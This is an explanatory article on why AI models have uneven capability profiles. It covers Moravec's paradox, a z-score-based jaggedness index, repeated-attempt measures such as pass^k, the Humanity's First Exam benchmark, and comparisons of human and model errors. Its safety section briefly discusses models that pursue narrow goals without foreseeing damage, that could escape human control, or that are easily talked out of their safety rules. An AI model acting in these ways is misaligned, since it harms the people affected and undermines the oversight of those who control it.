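# Uneven capability in AI models: why they fail easy tasks and how their errors differ from human ones

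## What an uneven capability profile is

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and their abilities are uneven in a way that people's are not. In early August 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, a problem that the mathematician Gowers ranked among the most important unsolved ones in group theory (*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, 2026). *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) tested leading models on 85 picture puzzles that take patience but no schooling, such as following a rope through its crossings or counting the separate patches of grass in an aerial photograph. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. OpenAI's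 GPT-5.5 got 10.6%, the best score of any model in the main test, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%.

The results on theorems and puzzles are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues tested publicly available models and newer ones have appeared since. But the same contrast also appears within a single model. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra on 55 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Astra scored 92.5 on mathematics problems with pictures, compared with 78.7 for humans. It scored below humans on counting objects (82.7 against 94.0) and visual recognition (77.0 against 98.9).

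Researchers call a model's capability profile jagged, or spiky, when its strengths and weaknesses across tasks differ markedly from the human pattern. The term covers three kinds of unevenness. One is between domains. Astra, for example, scores high in mathematics and low on visual tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the same kind with a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a best score of about 50% at reading clock faces.

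A model can solve one task and fail a nearly identical one because of a change that a person would ignore. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a school problem about picking kiwis to which researchers at Apple added the irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were a bit small. Every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. Those models are now old, but GPT-5.5 shows something similar in the puzzles of Zhang and colleagues. It counted the regions correctly in two of five pictures that a single program had generated from the same recipe, while the human participants got all five right.

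Unevenness between repeated attempts means that a model gets different results on the same question. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 56 physics research tasks and recorded 46 passes in 168 runs, or three runs per task. Since 46 is not divisible by three, Opus must have passed at least one task on one run and failed it on another. The total could equally come from a model that solves only 16 of the tasks, but does so almost every time, or from one that solves 46 of them on one run in three.

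Writers do not always say which kind of unevenness they mean. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) uses *jagged competence* to mean strong performance with failures on particular inputs, which is closest to unevenness between near-identical tasks. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) uses *jaggedness* more broadly, to include cases where a larger model does worse than a smaller one or where more computation lowers accuracy. These cases compare related models, or different settings of the same model, so they don't require a human score.

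### Where the idea comes from

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described the pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) roughly estimated that the average computer of the day was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about level with a person at chess and theorem-proving, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving through the real world.

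His explanation was evolutionary. Survival has depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it. Because everyone has the older skills, people mistake them for simple ones.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox, arguing in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, each scored for how hard it is for people and how hard it is for machines. Researchers instead ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is, and mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks will show an inverse relation between human and machine difficulty whether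 or not one exists across all tasks. Narayanan adds that object recognition was a standard illustration of the paradox until neural networks made rapid progress on it around 2012, and that the same could happen with robotics. There is already some sign of this in *ManipScope* (2026), a test of simple robot manipulation such as setting a can on a coaster. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 185 of 240 episodes, although it failed all five times at lifting a pot onto a pad.

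Narayanan's argument seriously weakens the case for using the paradox to forecast what machines will be able to do next. The claim that capability is jagged survives because it is weaker. It requires only that human difficulty be a poor guide to machine difficulty, not that the two be inversely related. The evidence for it may still be biased by selection, since people collect and share the strangest-looking blunders, and these anecdotes are little help in estimating how common such blunders are.

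The word "jagged" entered the discussion in September 2023, in a paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues on an experiment with management consultants. They described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI may be able to do only one of two tasks that look equally difficult to the worker. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted about "jagged intelligence" on social media, giving the example of models that thought 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Mollick replied within three minutes to point out the earlier paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it, according to O'Toole (2026) in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

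Karpathy also claimed that human knowledge and problem-solving "are all highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood", as quoted in The Indian Express. That correlation makes the machine pattern surprising. Someone who can prove a new theorem can also count the patches of grass, and we routinely rely on that inference when deciding whom to trust with what. Mitchell makes the same point more cautiously, saying that in people, one skill can often predict similar ones. "Linearly" is surely too strong, since plenty of good mathematicians cannot draw, but the correlation alone is enough for the argument.

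### How a language model is made and used

To prepare text for a language model, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The numbers pass through a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations governed by billions of adjustable values called weights. The network then outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In training, the developers run the network over enormous quantities of text with the next token hidden, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to give the token that followed a higher probability. In an example from The Yale Review, the words "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he" should make "deserved" likely and "grapes" very unlikely.

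Throughout training, a language model's target is the next token, and it picks up other skills as by-products. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, demonstrates this at a small scale with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He invented a language of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the gap and a full stop. Each sentence starts with 16 tokens that describe the starting board, continues with one token for each move, and ends with the full stop once the puzzle is solved. A model that continues these sentences correctly solves the puzzle, although it only ever predicts the next token.

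A network at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on conversations. They also pay people to pick the best of several replies, and use those choices to adjust the weights again. A later addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts many problems, an automatic check such as an answer key or a test suite marks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. This method suits mathematics and programming, where answers can be marked automatically, better than tasks like writing a tactful letter, for which few people would know how to write such a check.

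When someone asks the finished model a question, the network computes probabilities for the next token, the software draws one token at random in proportion to them, and the network runs again on the text with that token added. Engineers call this sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. If one continuation has a probability of 80% and another 20%, about one run in five takes the less likely one, and every later token depends on that choice. Small risks add up over a long answer. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, all ten are right in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰), unless the model later corrects a mistake. An operator can instead set the software to take the most likely token every time. This removes most of the variation, but if the most likely token is wrong, the answer is wrong every time.

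Most current models write intermediate text before they answer, and reasoning effort is how much of it a model may produce. Each extra token gives the model another pass through the network with its earlier working as input, so it can do a long calculation in stages. Extra reasoning doesn't help with every task. Zhang and colleagues ran several of their models at every available effort setting, and the extra reasoning barely narrowed the gap between the models and the human participants.

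Tools changed the result more. A model can produce tokens that other software treats as commands, such as to run a program or search the web, and a model that works through a task this way is called an agent. Agents that wrote and ran their own image-analysis code solved between 24.7% and 50.6% of the same puzzles. These scores are well above 10.6%, but even the best is only about half the human score. A score for "GPT-5.5" or "Claude" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the effort setting and the tools used.

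### Easy for whom

An elementary task is one that people find easy. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) therefore call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric" concept in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind. No one is equally good at everything, and even the average abilities of a large group are uneven. Morris and colleagues call a model smooth if its relative strengths and weaknesses match those of people, which would include a model that beat people by the same margin on every task.

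A jagged profile is therefore defined by how a model's scores compare with people's, so it can't be identified from the model's scores alone. In the tests of Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.8 on understanding documents and charts and 93.1 on locating an object in an image from a description. Those scores are nearly equal, but people scored 89.3 on the first task and about 96 on the second, so Astra is ahead of people on the first and behind them on the second.

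The relation also changes over time, and models have changed quickly. About five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of school problems where children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. Gowers reasoned in August 2026 that models could not yet be better than all humans at all of mathematics, because, given their speed, they would then be producing far more results. By October, Mint was reporting that several hundred more open problems had been solved. A preprint that OpenAI released on 24 November claims to settle how fast matrix multiplication can in principle become, a question more than fifty years old. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), a machine has checked only part of the proof. Gowers expected his remarks to date quickly, but the hundreds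 of results do not refute them, because they could all come from the kinds of mathematics that suit the models.

By the same standard, a pocket calculator is far more jagged than any language model. Moravec's own example was the calculation of pi. In the nineteenth century, William Shanks spent several years working out 707 digits by hand, but a slip made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits, though it could not have recognised a person in a photograph. A calculator's unevenness puzzles nobody, because its keys make its purpose clear and no one expects it to do anything else. A language model accepts any question and replies in fluent prose, often in the first person, and users assume that if it can do a hard task it can also do an easy one, because that assumption has served them well with people.

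## Measuring unevenness across domains and across attempts

A contest mark of 13 out of 15 and a score of 41% on visual puzzles have no common unit, so subtracting one from the other tells nobody how uneven a model is. Morris and colleagues propose to measure each score against the spread of human scores on the same task. They take the average score of a group of people, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which is roughly how far a typical member of the group is from that average. If x is the model's score, its z-score is

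z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 2 puts the model two standard deviations above the human average, and a negative one puts it below.

Some z-scores would be enormous. A computer's lead at long multiplication would swamp every other task, and on a task that no human can do at all, σ is zero and the z-score is infinite. Morris and colleagues therefore set a limit C, for example 3, and replace anything above C with C and anything below −C with −C:

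z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

They concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. One remedy they suggest is to tie it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of people, which would set the limit at 2.3 or 3.1 if human scores follow a normal distribution.

The list of clipped scores, one for each task, is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, reduces the profile to a single number, the standard deviation of the clipped scores over the N tasks:

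J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

Here z̄′ is the model's average clipped score. J is zero if the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task. It reaches its maximum, C, if half the scores are at the upper limit and half are at the lower one.

The paper's worked example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a fifteen-question mathematics contest for strong American school students. ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. People averaged 6.24 correct answers on AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, for a z-score of 6.96/3.5, or 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1 people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, for a z-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, or about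 1.50.

| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

On these figures, Gemini became more capable and smoother from one version to the next, but two tasks are far too few to support that conclusion. Morris and colleagues present the figures only to illustrate the method, and leave measuring real models to later research.

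### What the index depends on

Part of the fall in J comes from the tests. Since AIME has fifteen questions, nobody can score higher than (15 − 6.24)/3.5, or 2.50, and full marks on ARC-AGI-1 come to only 1.57. Gemini 3 Pro missed 0.75 questions on AIME where its predecessor had missed 1.80, and it failed 25% of the ARC puzzles instead of 59%. That is a cut of about 58% in errors on both tests. By this standard it improved equally at both, and J fell because mathematics had less room left. A model with full marks on both tests would still have a J of 0.47. (The paper contains none of these calculations, but they follow from its figures.)

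The two human averages also describe different groups. The AIME figure comes from people who sat an invitational contest, and the ARC figure from people in general. Ordinary adults would do much worse at AIME, so both Gemini models would probably reach the upper limit of 3 in mathematics if compared with them. J would then be about 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one. Either baseline is defensible. Morris and colleagues recommend a representative sample of adults for general comparisons, and experts for tasks with safety or economic consequences, where it matters whether a model can match a professional. But mixing the two baselines in one profile makes its peaks and valleys hard to compare.

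Clipping solves the problem of extreme scores by discarding information about how extreme they are. A model four standard deviations above people on one task and forty above on another gets a 3 for both, and if all its scores are above 3, its J is zero. The same happens at the lower end, which matters more for elementary tasks. Suppose people average 96% on an easy test, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A model that gets 85% has a z-score of −3.7 and one that gets 10% has a z-score of −28.7, but both are clipped to −3. People usually differ less on easier tasks, so a smaller shortfall takes a model to the limit. The index is meant to capture surprising failures at easy tasks, but it can't distinguish a fairly weak model from one that fails almost every question.

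The choice of tasks matters at least as much. If the example used nine mathematics tests instead of one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on all of them, its J would fall from 1.50 to 0.90, almost exactly the value for Gemini 3 Pro, though the model itself would be unchanged. Mathematics and programming have many benchmarks because their answers are easy to mark, so a profile built from whatever tests exist would tend to make models look more even than one that gave each ability the same weight.

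Morris and colleagues discuss several principled ways to choose the tasks. A profile can follow the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as reasoning and memory, which would give it ten to twenty entries, few enough for an ordinary user to read. But it might miss skills that people do not have, and more research is needed to know whether a model that passes a memory test will do well at work that requires memory. Practical skills such as writing and coding are easier to interpret, but the European Commission's catalogue lists about 14,000 of them, and people could dispute any selection from it. A profile could also follow what people use models for, although it would always lag behind the models.

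In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological classification of human cognitive abilities, with a well-educated adult as the reference. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability. They also found a jagged profile, strong on tasks that draw on knowledge and very weak at storing new long-term memories. Each ability contributes at most a tenth of the total, so a model gains nothing from being far better than people at mathematics. This suits their purpose of finding out what a model still lacks. The z-scores of Morris and colleagues also register an advantage over people, at least up to the limit, and they take account of how much people differ. Neither method's summary figure shows how a model's scores vary across abilities. A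 total of 50% in Hendrycks's method could belong to a model that scores half marks on all ten abilities or to one that has mastered five and lacks the other five.

### How uneven a person would be

A J of zero is an odd standard of smoothness, because the human average meets it by definition but hardly any individual would. Morris and colleagues don't calculate an individual's J, but it follows from their formula if one ignores clipping.

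Take a random member of the baseline group and score this person on N tasks. Each z-score has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the group. J² is the average of the person's squared z-scores minus the square of their average z-score. The expected value of the first term is 1. The expected value of the second is the variance of an average of N scores, which is 1/N + ((N − 1)/N)·r, where r is the mean correlation between pairs of tasks. Subtracting gives

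expected J² = ((N − 1)/N) · (1 − r)

For ten tasks with a mean correlation r of 0.5, people's expected J² is 0.45, and its square root is 0.67. It would be zero only if r were 1, meaning that a person's result on one task determined their results on all the others.

If two tasks had a correlation of 0.5 and normally distributed scores, about one person in fifteen would have a J of at least 0.91, the value for Gemini 3 Pro, and only about one in 400 would reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro would then be unusually uneven for a person, but not bizarrely so. These fractions depend on an assumed correlation and on treating the two tests as if the same people had taken both, so they are not findings about Gemini. They do suggest that the J values of real individuals would be a better point of comparison than zero. Measuring those values would require giving the whole set of tests to the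 same people. The worked example has only a separate baseline for each test, so it can't provide them.

### What a profile could mean for safety

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Tests for those thresholds look for spikes in individual abilities. Morris and colleagues argue that developers should also track the floor, meaning the level that all of a model's abilities reach. An elaborate attack requires reasoning, programming and subject knowledge together, so a model that is strong in only one of them is likely to fail. A rising floor would be an early sign that a model is becoming able to carry out the whole attack. Morris and colleagues also expect a higher floor to make new spikes more likely, though they offer no data on this.

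The paper argues that jaggedness could either increase or reduce risk. A model that is superb at coding but poor at judging context might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the damage, which the paper calls the "Golem Problem". But a model with large gaps may also be unable to act for long without human help, and so may be less likely to escape human control than one with more even capabilities. Both arguments seem plausible, and the paper calls for empirical research rather than choosing between them.

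J would not be much help in setting a safety threshold, because it doesn't depend on which abilities are strong. A model far above people at breaking into computers and far below them at recognising harmful requests has the same J as a model with the two scores swapped. Setting the threshold would require the profile itself. Morris and colleagues present the profile as the richer measure, and their examples rely on it, contrasting a persuasive model that gets facts wrong with one that is good at cyberattacks and easy to talk out of its safety rules.

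Whether a model's best or worst performance matters more depends on the use. The personal essay *On Jaggedness* points out that a single correct proof settles a mathematical problem, however many bad attempts came before it, but one catastrophic failure can outweigh any number of successes if the harm is irreversible. The essay adds that when jaggedness is high, it is misleading to evaluate a model by its worst-case performance. One reason is that if people judge a very uneven model by its weakest ability, its strongest ones may be far beyond human level by the time the weakest catches up.

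Morris and colleagues expect very jagged models to complement workers, because people remain valuable for the tasks a model does badly. A smooth model might have little effect on employment until it became cheaper than labour, and then replace whole occupations quickly. A profile would also give governments advance notice. If models' ability to find software vulnerabilities is rising unusually fast, operators of banks and power grids can prepare before attackers benefit. All of this is conjecture, since nobody had measured J for a broad set of tasks when the paper appeared. These effects also depend on what users can get out of a model in practice. An unskilled prompt or a bad interface can create gaps that no benchmark shows, and tools can close others, so Morris and colleagues want separate measurements of the unevenness that users perceive.

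### Correlated scores and uneven profiles

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which seems at first to contradict the idea of a jagged profile. The research institute Epoch AI uses this correlation in its Capabilities Index. The underlying method, which Epoch developed with researchers at Google DeepMind, rates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty with a single number on a common scale. The further a model's capability is above a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its expected score. Other researchers have borrowed factor analysis from psychology to look for a general factor, a single quantity that accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests.

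One number can describe a model well even if its abilities are uneven, because the correlation concerns differences between models, while jaggedness concerns differences between a single model's abilities, relative to people. For example, three models could have z-scores of 0, 1 and 2 in mathematics and −3, −2 and −1 in visual perception. Each model is three standard deviations better at mathematics than at perception, which gives it a J of 1.5. The correlation across the three models is still perfect, because a gap that all the models share doesn't affect it.

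The correlation also depends on which models a study includes. Among children aged five to fifteen, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, in a sample that runs from small, old models to large, recent ones, most of the variation is in overall strength. Among a few leading models released around the same time, a general factor may account for much less of the variation.

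Given the general factor, it is reasonable to expect a model that is better than other models at mathematics to be better than them at counting objects too. But the factor gives users no reason to infer, as they are tempted to, that the model counts objects as well as a mathematician does.

A capability score on this kind of scale has no obvious meaning on its own. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gives the example of a score of 2.54, and adds human baselines to the scale to make such scores easier to interpret. The baselines are useful, but a single scale can't faithfully represent a model with uneven capabilities, because it implies that whoever has the higher score should do better on every benchmark, apart from noise. In tests by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra did better than people on mathematics problems with pictures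 but worse on counting objects. At least two scales are needed to represent both results.

### Counting repeated attempts

The measures so far use one score per task, usually the share of questions that a model answers correctly, called accuracy or pass@1. A model that always fails the same three questions in a hundred has the same accuracy as one that fails three different questions each time, although a user would experience the two very differently.

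Researchers separate these cases by asking each question several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. If a model has probability p of answering a given question correctly and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its questions. It makes a difference that the averaging comes last, as two imaginary models with the same accuracy show:

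| Behaviour over 100 questions | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 97% of the time on every question | 97% | over 99.9% | 88.5% |
| Always right on 97, always wrong on 3 | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Repeating a question helps with the first model if someone can recognise the right answer among the four. It doesn't help with the second model, but that model's failures are predictable, so a user who knows which three questions it gets wrong can rely on it for the rest.

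Claude Opus 5.5's pass@1 of 27% on FrontierPhysics is compatible with very different values of pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, and pass^3, the share solved all three times. If the passes came from as few tasks as possible, pass@3 would be 29% and pass^3 would be 27%. If each pass came from a different task, they would be 82% and zero. A physicist who could check the answers would much prefer passes spread over many tasks, while one who had to trust them unchecked would prefer passes concentrated in a few.

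### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that applies these measures to elementary questions. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original question, called the seed, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark covers unevenness both between near-identical tasks and between attempts.

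Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. They put each prompt to a model six times, without web search, code or standing instructions, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The name of the main measure, family pass^4, is slightly misleading, because a model gets credit for a family only if it gives sixteen correct answers, from four attempts at each of the four prompts.

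Pass^4 requires only four samples, so the usual way to estimate it from six is to take all fifteen possible sets of four and count the sets without an error. If one of the six answers is wrong, only five sets have no errors, so the prompt loses two-thirds of its credit even before the other three prompts in the family are counted. With two wrong answers, only one set has no errors.

The best five models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, and all of them reached 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model can solve a family at least once. They averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires every answer to be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4, at 92.4%. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%, though it could solve nearly 99% of the families at least once. All 18 models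 had similar family pass@4 scores, and large differences between them appeared only on family pass^4.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in the image, and 23% to miscounting objects. The exam has more prompts with images (316) than text-only prompts (228). Even allowing for that, a prompt with an image produced about twice as many errors as one without, assuming that models made perceptual mistakes only on prompts with images. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning before the answer helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols, probably because of how images reach the model, which a later section explains.

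### Whether the failures cluster

Family pass^4 requires sixteen correct answers. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on each answer, it would get all sixteen right 61.4% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top five average 85.8%, which suggests that their errors are not independent. A reader who assumed that the 4 meant four answers might conclude that errors are roughly independent, because the expected score would then be 88.5% (0.97⁴), close to the actual average. Astra shows the same pattern. With its pass@1 of 97.8%, independent errors would give it a family pass^4 of 70%, but it achieved 92.4%.

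The failures therefore cluster in particular families. A model with 97% accuracy makes an average of 0.48 errors per sixteen answers. If those errors were independent, the model would fail 38.6% of the families by getting at least one answer wrong, with about 1.2 wrong answers in each. The top five models fail only 14.2% of the families, so each failed family must contain about 3.4 wrong answers on average. The top models are thus more reliable on most of these tasks than their accuracy alone would suggest, and much less reliable on a few.

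Clustering by family does not show which kind of unevenness caused a failure. Suppose a model gets twelve of the sixteen answers right. It may have got one prompt wrong on all four attempts, which is unevenness between near-identical tasks, or got each of the four prompts wrong once, which is unevenness between attempts. The family fails pass^4 in both cases. Pass^4 for single prompts, which Kelly and colleagues also define, distinguishes them, because three of the four prompts pass in the first case and none in the second.

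This qualifies the usual warning, which Rojas repeats, that small error rates compound over long tasks. If errors cluster as they do in this exam, a job whose steps all suit the model may succeed far more often than the warning implies. But a job with even one unsuitable step may fail nearly every time, and rerunning it will help less than it would if errors were independent. For users, finding the unsuitable steps is then more urgent than raising the model's average accuracy by another half a point.

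These rates come from questions selected for failure, so they don't describe ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote the seeds in May and June 2026 and tried each one four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They kept a seed only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong. A question that these models fail 1% of the time had an 18% chance of passing this filter, and one that they fail 10% of the time had an 88% chance. The seeds also had to pass a test of "Shock Value", which means that a failure had to look absurd for such a capable model. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that had spread on social media and wrote new questions involving the same kinds of task.

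The filter used older models than those that lead the ranking. It would have missed a question that the older models always answer correctly and GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes fails, so the exam may understate any weaknesses that appeared with the new models. Some seeds probably got in through a single unlucky answer and are not difficult for any model. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months and invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If new editions keep selecting for failure, a flat score over the years could just mean that the questions became harder as the models improved.

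The rankings are also fairly uncertain because they rest on only 136 independent families. Kelly and colleagues estimated their margins of error by drawing whole families at random 10,000 times, since the four prompts in a family are related and don't count as separate evidence. If each family either passes or fails, the 95% margin is roughly plus or minus four and a half points for Astra and nearly seven for Gemini 4 Carbon. The difference between the first and fifth models is probably real, but neighbours in the table could easily change places. Results for single skills are even less certain, and those for causal reasoning, for example, rest on two families.

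It is also unclear how well people would do on family pass^4, which requires correct answers to all four variations of a question on four attempts each. Faisal reports that every seed in the final set had correct answers from at least three of four human raters, who averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models score well above that on pass@1, even though the questions were chosen because people find them easy and models had failed them. If the raters' errors were independent, people would get all sixteen answers right only about 21% of the time. Their errors presumably cluster too, perhaps in the more tedious counting tasks, but one attempt per rater is not enough to find out. Measuring this would require the same people to answer every variation four times, and by the third round they might well be bored or remember their earlier answers.

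## How model errors compare with human errors

The best models outscore the human raters on Humanity's First Exam, but scores alone can't establish whether people and models make the same errors. A person and a model who each get 90 questions out of 100 right may have missed the same ten questions or ten different ones. On a question they both missed, they may have given different wrong answers, or reached the same wrong answer in different ways. Whether their errors match in one of these respects is weak evidence about the others.

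### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists distinguish slips from mistakes. In a slip, a person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, as when someone who means to pour milk on their cereal picks up the orange juice. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, as when a driver follows the route perfectly to a shop that moved last year. The distinction goes back to Donald Norman's work on everyday errors around 1980, and James Reason developed it in *Human Error* (1990).

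People usually notice a slip when they check, because the result differs from what they intended. Checking helps much less with a mistake, because the result is what they intended, and they may well defend it.

A language model's account of what it intended is unreliable, so the distinction between slips and mistakes has to rest on the solution itself. Choosing the correct formula and then miscopying a digit resembles a slip, while working correctly through the wrong formula resembles a mistake. Repeating the question can also help, because an error caused by random sampling should mostly disappear on another run, while one caused by a wrong rule should return. This test isn't conclusive, because a model can also carry out a good plan badly in the same way every time, for instance by miscounting the same crowded picture.

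### Failing on the same items

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency for the question of whether two solvers fail on the same items. If the solvers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on an expected share of the items:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency compares this with the share on which they actually agree, c_obs. The formula is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement beyond chance:

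κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two solvers with 90% accuracy would agree by chance (both right or both wrong) on 82% of items. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. Most of that 86% comes from easy items that both get right. Out of 100 items, each solver fails ten, and they share three of those failures, compared with one expected by chance.

Kappa cannot reach 1 when the solvers differ in accuracy. If people get 80% of the items right, a model gets 98% right, and people fail every item that the model fails, kappa is only 0.15. A low kappa between a very strong model and ordinary people therefore doesn't prove that the model fails items that people get right.

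Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image-recognition networks. Networks with quite different designs tended to fail on the same images, but their errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance.

If each item has many human and model attempts, researchers can compare item difficulty instead. They rank the items by the share of people who fail them and again by the share of model attempts that fail, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that is much more accurate than people can still have a high correlation with them if the items it fails most often are also the ones people fail most often.

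### Wrong answers as short programs

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared human and model errors on ARC-AGI-1, the puzzles about inferring a rule for coloured grids. They used answers from more than 1,700 people, who had up to three attempts at each puzzle. They also ran two reasoning models with downloadable weights ten times on each of 400 puzzles. The models were Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which they tested at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

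To find the rule behind each wrong answer, they gave Google's Gemini the answer and a short program that carries out the puzzle's correct rule. They asked it to change up to eight lines so that the program would produce the wrong answer instead. They then ran the altered program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing a mismatched cell or two on larger grids.

In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the odd one out red and every other shape blue. The most common wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red. A program that picks the rightmost shape reproduces this answer, and it fits the first two examples but not the third. Altered programs of this kind accounted for 49% of people's wrong answers and between 52% and 63% of the models'.

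These programs tend to be shorter than the correct ones. The method itself favours short programs, since it can replace or drop lines but never add any, so LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers as a control. On the puzzles with hand-written programs, people's errors produced programs 19.1% shorter than the correct program, compared with 5.2% for the control. The difference of 13.9 points suggests that people who get a puzzle wrong have often settled on too simple a rule. The models showed the same tendency, and it was stronger in the less accurate ones:

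| Model and reasoning effort | Accuracy | Shortening beyond the control | Errors from using the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9 points | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72.3% | 18.6 points | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51.0% | 23.3 points | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25.0% | 29.3 points | 42.6% |

The last column covers errors in which the operation is right but depends on the wrong feature, as in the example with the rightmost shape. This was also the most common type of error in people, making up 45.2% of the errors that LeGris and colleagues could reconstruct. People averaged 59.9% on a first attempt. They fall within the models' range on all three measures, although the human figures cover a larger set of puzzles.

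About 21% of the reconstructed human errors fit some of a puzzle's examples but not all of them. The share was similar for GPT-OSS at low effort and 40% for Qwen. LeGris and colleagues describe this as satisficing, which means accepting a good-enough solution instead of searching for the best one. People's partial rules fit the first examples on the screen more often than the last ones (41% against 17% on the same 400 puzzles), as they would if people formed a rule early and stopped checking it. But puzzle designers may also put the simplest examples first, which would produce the same pattern. Of the four model configurations, only GPT-OSS at high effort clearly showed this pattern.

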